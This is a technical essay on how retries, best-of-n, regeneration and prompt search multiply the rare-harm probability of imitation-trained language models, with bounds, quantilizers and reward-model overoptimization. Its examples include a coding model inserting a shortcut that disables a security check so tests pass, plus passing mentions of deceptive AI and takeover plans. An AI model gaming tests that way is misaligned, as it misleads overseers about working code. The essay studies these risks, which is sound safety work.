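# Hidden selection in AI pipelines: what regeneration, retries and prompt search do to an imitator's safety guarantee

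## What an imitator's guarantee says about a single call

Imitation learning trains an AI system to behave like people, using records of what they did. Large language models begin this way, learning to predict text that people wrote and then generating similar text. Some researchers argue that if the people in the records would almost never do a certain harmful thing, a faithful copy of them should almost never do it either. This safety argument applies to one run of the copy, but software built on language models often runs them many times and keeps only some of the outputs.

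Suppose a model that writes code produces a harmful shortcut once in a million calls, such as a line that switches off a security check so that a feature appears to work. A program around the model runs tests on the code, calls the model again whenever a test fails, and ships the first version that passes. Whether the one-in-a-million figure still applies to the shipped code depends on how hard the tests are to pass without the shortcut. If nearly every call passes, the program rarely retries and the figure still applies. If only one call in a thousand passes, and the shortcut always does, then one shipped version in a thousand contains the shortcut, because the program has discarded nearly all the harmless attempts. If only the shortcut can pass on some task, a program without a limit on its calls will eventually ship it.

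Programs of this kind are in ordinary use. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a command that takes a condition such as "all tests pass". After each turn, a smaller model reads the conversation and judges whether the condition holds. If it does not, Claude Code starts another turn, using the smaller model's reason as guidance. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a short guide to such loops, recommends a cap on the number of turns ("stop after 5 tries"), and its example for bug fixes has agents explore three solutions in parallel while a judge reviews them. A cap limits the total risk from retries. Five independent calls to the model in the earlier example have at most a five-in-a-million chance of producing the shortcut.

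### Terms

The *demonstrator*, τ, is the person or group whose behaviour the model learned to imitate, treated as a probability distribution over what they might do in a given situation. The *imitator*, μ, is the trained model, treated as the distribution of its output in one call with a given prompt. A *bad event*, E, is a set of outputs, or of whole sequences of actions, that the guarantee should keep rare. The demonstrator produces E with probability τ(E), and the imitator does so with probability μ(E).

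The *pipeline* consists of everything between the model and the final use, including prompts, software, checks, retries and the user's own choices. The *delivered output* is what someone finally uses, and π is its distribution. *Selection* is any rule that keeps some outputs or prompts and discards others according to how they turned out. In the coding example, E is the set of programs that contain the shortcut. There, μ(E) is one in a million, but π(E) could be anything from zero (if the tests happen to catch the shortcut) to one.

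### Why a good copy should be safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the most ambitious version of the informal argument. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, but an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Much of the paper responds to people who doubt that advanced imitators will imitate well. Krueger, for example, argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a competent imitator of human decisions should recover the planning process behind them, and so may come to contain an optimizer of its own. This dispute is about whether training produces a good copy. Selection would remain a problem even if Cohen and Hutter were right on every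 point, because a loop can also pick out the rare behaviour of a perfect copy.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the formal version of the argument. It derives an upper bound on the probability of an event when the imitator acts from the probability of that event when the demonstrator acts the whole time. The setting is demanding because the imitator starts out ignorant, acts in a world that never resets, and learns as it goes from a demonstrator it can ask for help.

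The algorithm keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it uses only the models with the highest weights. A model belongs to this top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer picks. For each possible action, the imitator uses the smallest probability that any top model gives. Suppose the top set contains two models, and one gives a 1 percent chance that the demonstrator would delete a certain file, while the other gives a chance of one in a billion. The imitator then deletes the file on its own with probability one in a billion.

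When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. In the paper's toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidate models chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. At one point the top models' probabilities for one choice ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

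The proof rests on a simple inequality. As long as the true demonstrator is in the top set, the minimum cannot exceed the true probability, so the imitator picks an action unaided with probability at most τ(action). Asking for help adds θ × τ(action). Altogether each action becomes at most (1 + θ) times as likely as under the demonstrator, and over many steps these factors multiply. Two further results keep the product in check. The truth stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w(τ), where w(τ) is the prior weight on the true demonstrator. And the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

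$$s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\tau)} + 12\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, so requests for help become rare.

Theorem 5, "Preserving Unlikeliness", puts these together. Fix a number of steps t, let E be any set of t-step histories of actions and observations, and let G be the event that the truth never leaves the top set. Write $P_\mu$ for probabilities when the imitator runs and $P_\tau$ for probabilities when the demonstrator chooses every action. Then

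$$P_\mu(E \cap G) \;\le\; \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_\tau(E)} \;-\; 3\log\log\!\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_\tau(E)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

(The paper writes B for the bad event and E for G.) The theorem requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is infeasible in many contexts. It also requires a "fair" setting, in which neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an earlier action.

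The ceiling falls towards zero as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. This holds for every event, so nobody has to list the bad ones beforehand. But the ceiling is numerically very weak, dropping below 1 only when $P_\tau(E)$ is smaller than roughly $\exp(-(t^2 s)^{1/3})$. In a lenient case with one step, two actions, a prior weight of one half on the truth and α = 0.01, s is 120 million, and the ceiling is below 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability is under about 10⁻²¹⁴. The ceiling also leaves out the histories in which the truth drops out of the top set, which in this case could add another 2 percent. A smaller α shrinks that remainder but increases s. The result therefore shows that a guarantee of this form can exist under strict conditions, but nobody could use it to certify a one-in-a-million risk.

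*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) obtains a much tighter bound of the same type from a different set-up. It assumes that s of k models are safe, without knowing which, and favours outputs that several models could have produced. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains. For every prompt and every set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If R is 10 and that average is one in a million, the bound is one in 100,000. The drawback is that the algorithm may abstain often, because even benign language models can overlap very little in the outputs they are likely to produce.

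Both methods are safe partly because they sometimes decline to answer, and a pipeline can remove that protection. If software resubmits the prompt after each abstention, m submissions amount to mR rounds and the bound grows m-fold. If it draws another sample each time the imitator would ask the demonstrator for help, it divides every action's probability by 1 − θ. When the top models disagree so much that θ is 0.999, an action can become a thousand times as likely as the minimum rule allowed.

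### Which kind of closeness training provides

Ordinary language models carry no such theorem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the minimum-taking imitator as intractable and know of no state-of-the-art language model whose training reflects the idea. What ordinary training makes small is a KL divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q,

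$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL(P‖Q) averages over outcomes drawn from P, so the order of P and Q matters. Suppose there are only two outcomes, E and not-E. If people do E once in a million times and the imitator does it once in a hundred, the imitator does E ten thousand times too often. Yet both divergences look small: with natural logarithms, KL(τ‖μ) is about 0.010 and KL(μ‖τ) about 0.082. If people never do E and the imitator still does it once in a hundred times, KL(τ‖μ) remains about 0.010, but KL(μ‖τ) is infinite.

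Training on human data reduces KL(τ‖μ), which is an average over what *people* do, so an outcome they never choose has no weight. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use the same two-outcome construction to show that a system can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the people in the direction that training controls, while the system remains infinitely far from the people. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives a more concrete example from robotics, in which an expert driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and a learner that minimizes KL(τ‖μ) steers between the two and crashes. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) favours the opposite direction because it keeps the learner away from behaviour that the expert never showed. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator also has a bound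 in that safer direction, again provided that the truth stays in the top set.

For an ordinary model, then, μ(E) has to be measured. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. The company takes past conversations, replaces the old model's reply with a single reply from the new model, and counts how often each kind of misbehaviour appears. Reinforcement learning has made these models more than pure imitators, but the rate means the same thing. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss the shortcut in the coding example. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the procedure a single-turn approximation of deployment in the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

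### Three assumptions behind the figure

A rate measured this way describes one draw from a prompt that nobody picked for its results, with every output counted regardless of its content. Pipelines violate all three conditions, and the violations have different effects.

If a company calls the coding model a million times and uses every output, each output still has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the shortcut, but the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. The second figure matters more for harm that needs to happen only once, such as a password leak. The assumption of a single draw fails when a user asks for another answer to the same prompt (regeneration) or when a failed test leads to a retry.

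Regeneration and retries also discard the answers a user dislikes and the outputs that fail, so what remains is no longer a representative sample of what the model writes. The possible effect depends on the number of draws, because choosing one of n independent outputs raises the probability of any event at most n-fold. Even with a single draw, discarding outputs can change how common an event is among those that remain. Suppose a check blocks 999 outputs in a thousand and nobody calls the model again. At most one request in a million then ends with the shortcut in use, but the shortcut may still make up one in a thousand of the programs that pass the check, in which case a reviewer who looks only at accepted code will see it at that higher rate.

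Prompt search breaks the remaining assumption, that nobody chose the prompt for its results. An average rate of one in a million over all prompts could come from one prompt in a million on which the model always writes the shortcut. People who write prompts for their own reasons will hardly ever use that prompt, but an optimizer that tries thousands of variants and keeps the one whose code passes the most tests may be led straight to it. The pipeline can then deliver the shortcut every time, even if it makes only one call and discards nothing. Retries can also break this assumption. When Claude Code passes the reason for a failed verdict to the next turn, the new prompt depends on the result of the earlier output.

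A bound that holds for each prompt separately, like that of Kalai and colleagues, still holds after the search, but only in a limited sense. It compares the result with the safest models on the prompt the search found, so if those models all behave badly on that prompt, the bound allows the pipeline to behave badly too. With a human demonstrator, the comparison is with what people would do if given that prompt, and an optimizer may well choose a prompt that no person has ever seen.

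## How far choosing among samples can change what is delivered

As long as the prompt stays the same, the number of outputs to choose from limits how far selection can change what is delivered. This section derives that limit and then examines what selection does within it, which depends on how the outputs score.

### Counting the draws

Suppose a program draws n outputs independently from μ and delivers one of them unchanged. The rule that makes the choice can be anything, including a test suite, a user's taste, or an adversary who reads all n outputs and wants E to happen. Even the adversary can deliver an output in E only if at least one draw landed there. Each draw misses E with probability 1 − μ(E), so all n miss with probability (1 − μ(E))ⁿ. Therefore

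$$\pi(E) \;\le\; 1 - (1-\mu(E))^n \;\le\; n\,\mu(E).$$

The second step holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. An adversary who delivers a bad output whenever one appears among the draws reaches the first ceiling exactly, so no lower ceiling can hold for every rule. The two ceilings are almost equal when E is rare. With n = 8 and μ(E) = 10⁻⁶, both are about 8 in a million. The gap is larger for common events. If a single call produces E one time in ten, the first ceiling for eight draws is 57 percent and the second, n·μ(E), is 80 percent.

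The *selection factor* of a pipeline is the largest factor by which selection can multiply the probability of any event, compared with a single call. When the pipeline chooses one of n draws, the selection factor is at most n. A judge that picks one of three parallel bug fixes can therefore at most triple the risk of a harmful shortcut, however the judge works and whichever outputs count as harmful.

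The n-fold limit holds even if the draws are correlated, as long as each draw on its own has probability μ(E) of landing in E. It fails if the program combines pieces of several outputs, since pieces that are harmless separately can be harmful together. It also holds only if the number of draws is capped and the prompt does not depend on earlier results.

### Why a KL figure says much less

The most studied selection rule is *best-of-n*, which draws n independent outputs, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers usually measure its effect with the KL divergence KL(π‖μ).

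To calculate it, rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the multiple by which best-of-n changes the probability of an output at position u. The average logarithm of this multiple, over delivered outputs, is the divergence:

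$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 8 this comes to 1.20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The formula assumes a continuous ranking in which no two draws coincide, but a language model can write the same answer twice, and a repeated answer adds nothing to the choice. In the paper's simplest example, two outputs are equally likely and one scores higher. Best-of-n delivers the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit.

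The error depends on how varied the outputs are. If no single output has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for eight draws of long, open-ended text. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at about 20 draws for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where the model nearly always gives one of the same few answers.

Even an exact KL figure is a weak guarantee about a rare event. Write p for π(E) and m for μ(E). Sorting all outputs into just two classes, E and not-E, can only lower the divergence, so

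$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) \;\ge\; p\log\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-m} \;\ge\; p\log\frac{1}{m} - \log 2.$$

The last step uses the fact that p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never below −log 2, and drops a term that cannot be negative. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(E) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) + \log 2}{\log\left(1/\mu(E)\right)}.$$

With a divergence of 1.20 and μ(E) = 10⁻⁶, the KL bound is 14 percent. The algebra loosens it only a little. Solving the two-class inequality numerically shows that a distribution 1.20 nats from the model can produce E as often as 11 percent of the time. Counting draws, by contrast, gave a bound of 8 in a million. Making E a million times rarer, with μ(E) = 10⁻¹², only halves the KL bound to about 7 percent, because the bound depends on μ(E) only through its logarithm.

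A system that sits 1.20 nats from a safe model could be best-of-8 or a fine-tuned model that misbehaves one time in nine, and the distance alone doesn't show which. Best-of-8 can never do as much damage as that fine-tuned model. Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound could help risk-management teams guarantee that a deployed system stays close to a safe reference. For rare harms, such a team would learn more from the number of draws the system makes.

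*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) finds that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. It also warns that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Other divergences are better suited to a safety guarantee. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) extends the best-of-n analysis to a broad class of divergences and gets tighter bounds from Rényi divergences when more is known about the tails. A Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, and higher orders give more weight to the outputs whose probability has risen most. At infinite order it equals the logarithm of the selection factor, so a bound on it limits how much the probability of any event can rise.

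### Selection can lower the risk too

The n-fold ceiling is the worst case. The actual change in E's probability depends on where E's outputs rank. The table assumes that a single call produces E with probability 0.1 percent and that the pipeline uses best-of-n.

| How outputs in E score | 8 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relation to the score | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Always highest | 0.8% | 9.5% | 63% |
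| In a narrow band at the 90th percentile | 0.4% | 0.0003% | practically 0 |
| Always lowest | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ |

In the bottom row, the pipeline delivers a bad output only if every draw is bad, which happens with probability μ(E)ⁿ. Selection then makes the system much safer than a single call.

With eight draws, outputs above roughly the 74th percentile become more common and those below it become rarer. More draws raise this threshold, which explains the third row. An output at the 90th percentile gains from the first few draws because it beats most of its competitors. Its probability peaks at nine or ten draws, at almost four times the single-call value, then falls sharply because the draws nearly always include something better. A team that tested this pipeline at eight draws would see the risk rise and might wrongly conclude that 100 draws would be worse.

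Safety gains as large as those in the bottom row require a scorer that almost never makes a mistake. Suppose a scorer gives 99 percent of bad outputs the lowest score but gives the other 1 percent the top score. Nearly all the risk then comes from that 1 percent. A single call produces one of these high-scoring bad outputs with probability 0.001 percent, and eight draws raise this to 0.008 percent. That is still about twelve times better than no selection, but far worse than 10⁻²⁴. With 100 draws the rate is back to 0.1 percent, the same as without selection. As a rule of thumb, selecting among n draws with such a scorer helps only if it gives the top score to less than 1/n of bad outputs.

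### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed building the ceiling into the design of an AI system. Her *quantilizer* is an alternative to a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. It starts from a distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their original probabilities. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, picking from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent at most 100 times.

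A quantilizer divides the probability of each action in the top fraction by q and sets the rest to zero (an action that straddles the boundary gets something in between). No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most 1/q times what it was. The designers do not have to know what the cost is. If it is 1 for outputs in E and 0 for all others, the result is π(E) ≤ μ(E)/q, which is the n-draw ceiling with n = 1/q.

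Taylor also showed that quantilizers achieve the best possible average score when no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. They do this by raising the probabilities of the top actions to that limit until the total reaches 1. With q = 1/8, the average pick is at about the 94th percentile, compared with the 89th for best-of-8. Both methods have a selection factor of 8, so their worst case for a bad event is the same. But the quantilizer looks considerably riskier when judged by KL divergence from the trusted distribution, which is log 8, or 2.08 nats, compared with 1.20 for best-of-8.

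In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers using a language model that imitates people as the trusted distribution, and concludes that quantilizing gains power only by giving up safety. A single sample from a model that imitates good people is very unlikely to be a plan for taking over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Taking the best of 1/q samples makes improbable outputs more accessible, whether they are brilliant or disastrous. The chosen sample might be the work of an exceptional biologist or of a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation required. A thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection (log₂ 1000), and the same computation might achieve more in a larger model.

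One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize without any trusted distribution, in cases where the training data really are safe and the task needs only light filtering. They were never supposed to make generative models safer. This commenter worried more that the training data might not be safe, and suggested that training a second model on the filtered outputs could avoid much of the computation. Another proposed feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that what it models as good work gradually improves. Jermyn was not reassured, since a gradual path could still lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous system.

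Jermyn is right that selection can raise the probability of brilliant and disastrous outputs by the same maximum factor, 1/q. But if the score separates them, a correct chemistry result may gain the full factor while a disastrous plan becomes no more likely. Even a full 1/q increase in the risk of disaster can be acceptable. With q = 0.01 and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per sample, the risk is at most one in ten million. The trade is bad when the task is so hard that q has to be tiny, or when nobody knows the chance of disaster per sample.

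Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that the guarantee can hold even when hidden losses are unlimited, as long as the hidden effects of the trusted actions are not too bad on average. This is more precise than a further reply, which was that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden loss has no upper limit. The guarantee can fail when hidden *benefits* are unlimited. If people's ordinary actions sometimes do enormous unseen good, this can cancel out enormous unseen harm in the average, and a quantilizer may keep the harmful actions while dropping the beneficial ones. Only pure imitation then has any guarantee. Carey argues in *When to use quantilization* that fully general, autonomous tasks probably have such unlimited benefits, and that whether quantilizers suit narrower tasks is still open. The simpler bound, π(E) ≤ μ(E)/q, holds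 in every case because it limits the probability of harm, which hidden benefits cannot offset.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a flawed score. In one, the system had to drive a car to a finish line but received points for moving to the right. In another, it had to make a one-legged robot hop forward but received points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which the system could earn unintended points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task. They beat a reinforcement learner on the true objective in all three environments because the learner exploited each flaw. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory guaranteed their performance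 only for pinball, so the guarantee did not predict where they would be useful. One reason may be that the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers.

### When the scorer is wrong

For language models, the score usually comes from a *reward model*, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its scores are an imperfect proxy for what people want, so as n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to pick an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

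Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of this effect. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its verdicts to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then selected answers by the proxy's score. The gold score first rose with n and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

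$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

fitted well, where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, while a larger language model peaked at almost the same divergence. The curve returns to zero at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL. If answers were best at 20 draws, selection would be worse than useless beyond roughly 10,000.

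*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the newest work of this kind, uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It derives an upper limit on performance from information theory and fits the measurements with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, both for best-of-n and for a smoother way of shifting the model towards high scores.

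Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to explain the shape of the curve. Their theorem allows four patterns as selection gets stronger: true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. In the original version, the theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, but some of these measures produce other patterns. Suppose outputs between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the proxy score are worth 10, the top 0.2 percent are worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. Under best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.202 with one draw to 0.204 with two, falls to 0.024 with ten, and then rises towards 1. The four patterns cover best-of-n when true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Without that condition, a test with few draws cannot rule out a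 later reversal.

In one of their experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They made the proxy score equal to the true score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When this reversal affected only the top 5 percent of answers, tuned selection beat plain best-of-n by 10 percent in true score from about 50 draws onwards. So small a flaw matters because plain best-of-n picks an answer from the faulty 5 percent with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at 14 draws and reaches 92 percent at 50.

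In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some proxies, the true score showed the familiar rise and fall. With others, selection lowered the true score from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all. These results measure average quality, which is a poor guide to rare harm. A one-in-a-million output would appear about ten times among the ten million answers. If it always scored highest, best-of-1,000 would deliver it about once in a thousand requests, and the average would hardly move.

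One remedy is to select less sharply. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the proxy score and β (unrelated to the β in Gao's curve) controls how strongly high scores count. At β = 0 every output is equally likely to be picked, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) finds that softer selection reduces the harm from a poor proxy. In the 2025 workshop version, Aminian and colleagues tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts from a safety dataset, and a language model judged true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softer selection limited the fall.

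Their theory bounds how far best-of-n can fall short of the best possible answer. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, but the part that comes from the proxy's errors does not. It equals the proxy's largest error multiplied by 1/√P + 1/√P′, where P and P′ are the model's probabilities of producing a top answer by the proxy's standard and by the true one. If both are one in 10,000 and the largest error is 1 percent of the reward range, this part alone is twice the range. The bound therefore explains why more draws cannot make up for a bad proxy, but an engineer could not use it to choose n.

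Soft selection has a further advantage for safety. If scores lie between 0 and R, an output has the best chance of winning when it scores R and its n − 1 rivals all score 0. The selection factor is therefore at most

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\beta R}},$$

and Aminian and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence is the logarithm of this expression. With βR = 1 and eight draws, the factor is at most 2.2, where ordinary best-of-8 allows 8. Even with unlimited draws it never exceeds e^{βR}, here about 2.7, so a one-in-a-million event stays below three in a million.

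Softening the choice gives a smaller gain when the scorer is good, and someone has to choose β. Khalaf and colleagues' method for setting β needs a sample of outputs with true scores, from people or from a more expensive model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still picks the highest-scoring output but changes the score. It starts from the same rise and fall, seen with several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its remedy, "caution", applies pessimism from reinforcement learning so that selection can keep benefiting from extra draws without favouring outputs whose scores the reward model has inflated.

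## Users who regenerate answers

Most chatbots let people ask for another answer to the same question, usually with a button marked "regenerate" or "try again". Someone who keeps pressing it until they like an answer selects the pipeline's output, as a reward model does in best-of-n. The number of draws isn't fixed in advance, as it is in best-of-n.

Suppose someone asks a model about a mole that has started to bleed. The model recommends seeing a doctor in 95 percent of its answers and calls the mole harmless in the other 5 percent. The user is frightened, wants reassurance, and regenerates the answer until the model calls the mole harmless. The chance of getting that answer within n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 19 percent for four tries and 64 percent for twenty. With unlimited tries it is certain, even though the chance on each call is still 5 percent.

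Some products limit the number of tries. In March 2026, Character.AI, a service for role-play with chatbots, announced limits on regeneration for free users (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The company cited the cost of computing and exempted paying subscribers. Users have repeated an unconfirmed figure of ten regenerations a day. Under that limit, the frightened user would still have a 43 percent chance of false reassurance on the first day.

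### Three ways of asking again

Pressing regenerate normally draws a new answer from the same prompt. According to the guidelines of Cloudscape, a design system for software interfaces, regenerating a response removes every message that came after it, and the conversation continues from that earlier point. Unlike a doctor who is asked the same question twenty times, the model has no memory of its previous answers, so the draws are independent and the n-fold ceiling applies.

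Some regenerate buttons let users change the prompt. Dartmouth Research Computing's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu with the options "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise", which the software passes to the model as feedback. If a user chooses "More Concise", the shorter answer might be more likely to leave out a warning.

Rephrasing the question also creates a new prompt, with its own probability of a bad answer. The 5 percent figure for "My mole has started bleeding" can't be used to estimate the figure for "It's normal for a mole to bleed a bit, isn't it?" If the second wording produces false reassurance 30 percent of the time, a user who tries each wording twice has a 56 percent chance of getting it at least once, compared with 19 percent for a user who tries the first wording four times.

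Complaining in the same chat has a different effect, because the next answer then depends on both the rejected answer and the user's objection. The model might repeat its warning, or it might become more likely to reassure the user after each complaint. If the chance of reassurance rose from 5 to 10, 20 and then 40 percent over four answers, the user would have a 59 percent chance of hearing it at least once. A safety test that sends each question once would not detect this rise.

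### Counting the user's contribution in bits

Let A be the set of answers that the user would accept. The *acceptance rate*, p, is the probability that a single call produces one of them. A user who regenerates without limit ends up with a draw from the model's distribution restricted to A, so for any bad event E,

$$\pi(E) = \frac{\mu(E \cap A)}{p} \;\le\; \frac{\mu(E)}{p}.$$

The selection factor is therefore 1/p, or 20 in the mole example, the same as for a quantilizer that samples from the top 5 percent. Its logarithm to base 2 measures the user's contribution in bits:

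$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} = \log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits}.$$

Each bit of selection can at most double the probability of an event. A user who accepts half of all answers adds one bit, and one who accepts every answer adds none. If the frightened user stops after four tries and accepts the last answer, the selection factor falls to 3.7, or 1.9 bits.

As with best-of-n, this is an upper bound. Someone who regenerates until the answer is short might also contribute 4.3 bits, but the risk stays at 5 percent if an answer's length is unrelated to how reassuring it is.

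The essayist Gwern used this kind of accounting in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* to estimate how much a person adds to an AI-generated picture. For one illustration made with the image generator Midjourney, Gwern put the total at under 65 bits. The text prompt contributed up to 20 bits, and choosing among samples contributed up to another 20. Most of the rest came from a style reference and from about 9,000 earlier ratings used to tailor the software to Gwern's taste. A blogger who takes the first picture from a prompt of one to three words adds fewer than 10 bits.

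Gwern's figure for choosing assumes up to ten rounds of picking one picture out of four, at 2 bits a round, for a total of up to 20 bits. Adding the rounds is correct if each one starts from the previous winner, for example by asking for variations on it. If the user instead generates ten separate batches from the same prompt, picking the best picture is a choice of one in forty, which contributes at most 5.3 bits. A safety guarantee is much weaker at 20 bits, which allow a rare event to become a million times as likely, than at 5.3 bits, which allow it to become 40 times as likely.

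Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure something else. They ask how much of a text's information came from the prompt. With x for the prompt and y for the text, the measure is

$$\phi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}, \qquad I(y) = -\log P(y), \quad I(y \mid x) = -\log P(y \mid x),$$

where the probabilities come from a language model. A prompt that contained a passage and asked the model to rewrite it in the second person scored 0.93. A request for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 0.16. On 1,500 pairs of examples whose scores differed by more than 0.1, the measure agreed with human annotators about which showed the larger human contribution 96 percent of the time.

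This measure would register a leading question, because the prompt makes the reassuring answer more probable, but it would miss regeneration. The twentieth answer about the mole has the same prompt as the first, so the same text would get the same score on either try. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting AI outputs can itself be a significant creative contribution. The user's selection may account for a tiny share of the text's information. If the answer contains 200 bits of information beyond the question, the user's 4.3 bits are about 2 percent. But the fact that the answer calls the mole harmless carries only 4.3 bits, all of which came from the user's selection.

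### How often people ask again

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no figures for how often people regenerate their assistants' replies. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, reported in a post accompanying a 2023 paper that users retried around 20 percent of replies. The app was then serving more than 70 million replies a day. If every user accepted 80 percent of replies to every prompt, regeneration could raise the probability of any event by at most a quarter. However, the average is a poor guide to individual risk, because a few users who reject nearly everything would barely change it.

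The nearest evidence for ChatGPT is a May 2023 survey of 526 users. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) found that 62.9 percent had given feedback when the interface asked whether a regenerated response was better, worse or the same. The sample was not representative because they sought people who submit feedback, and the survey did not measure what share of answers people regenerate.

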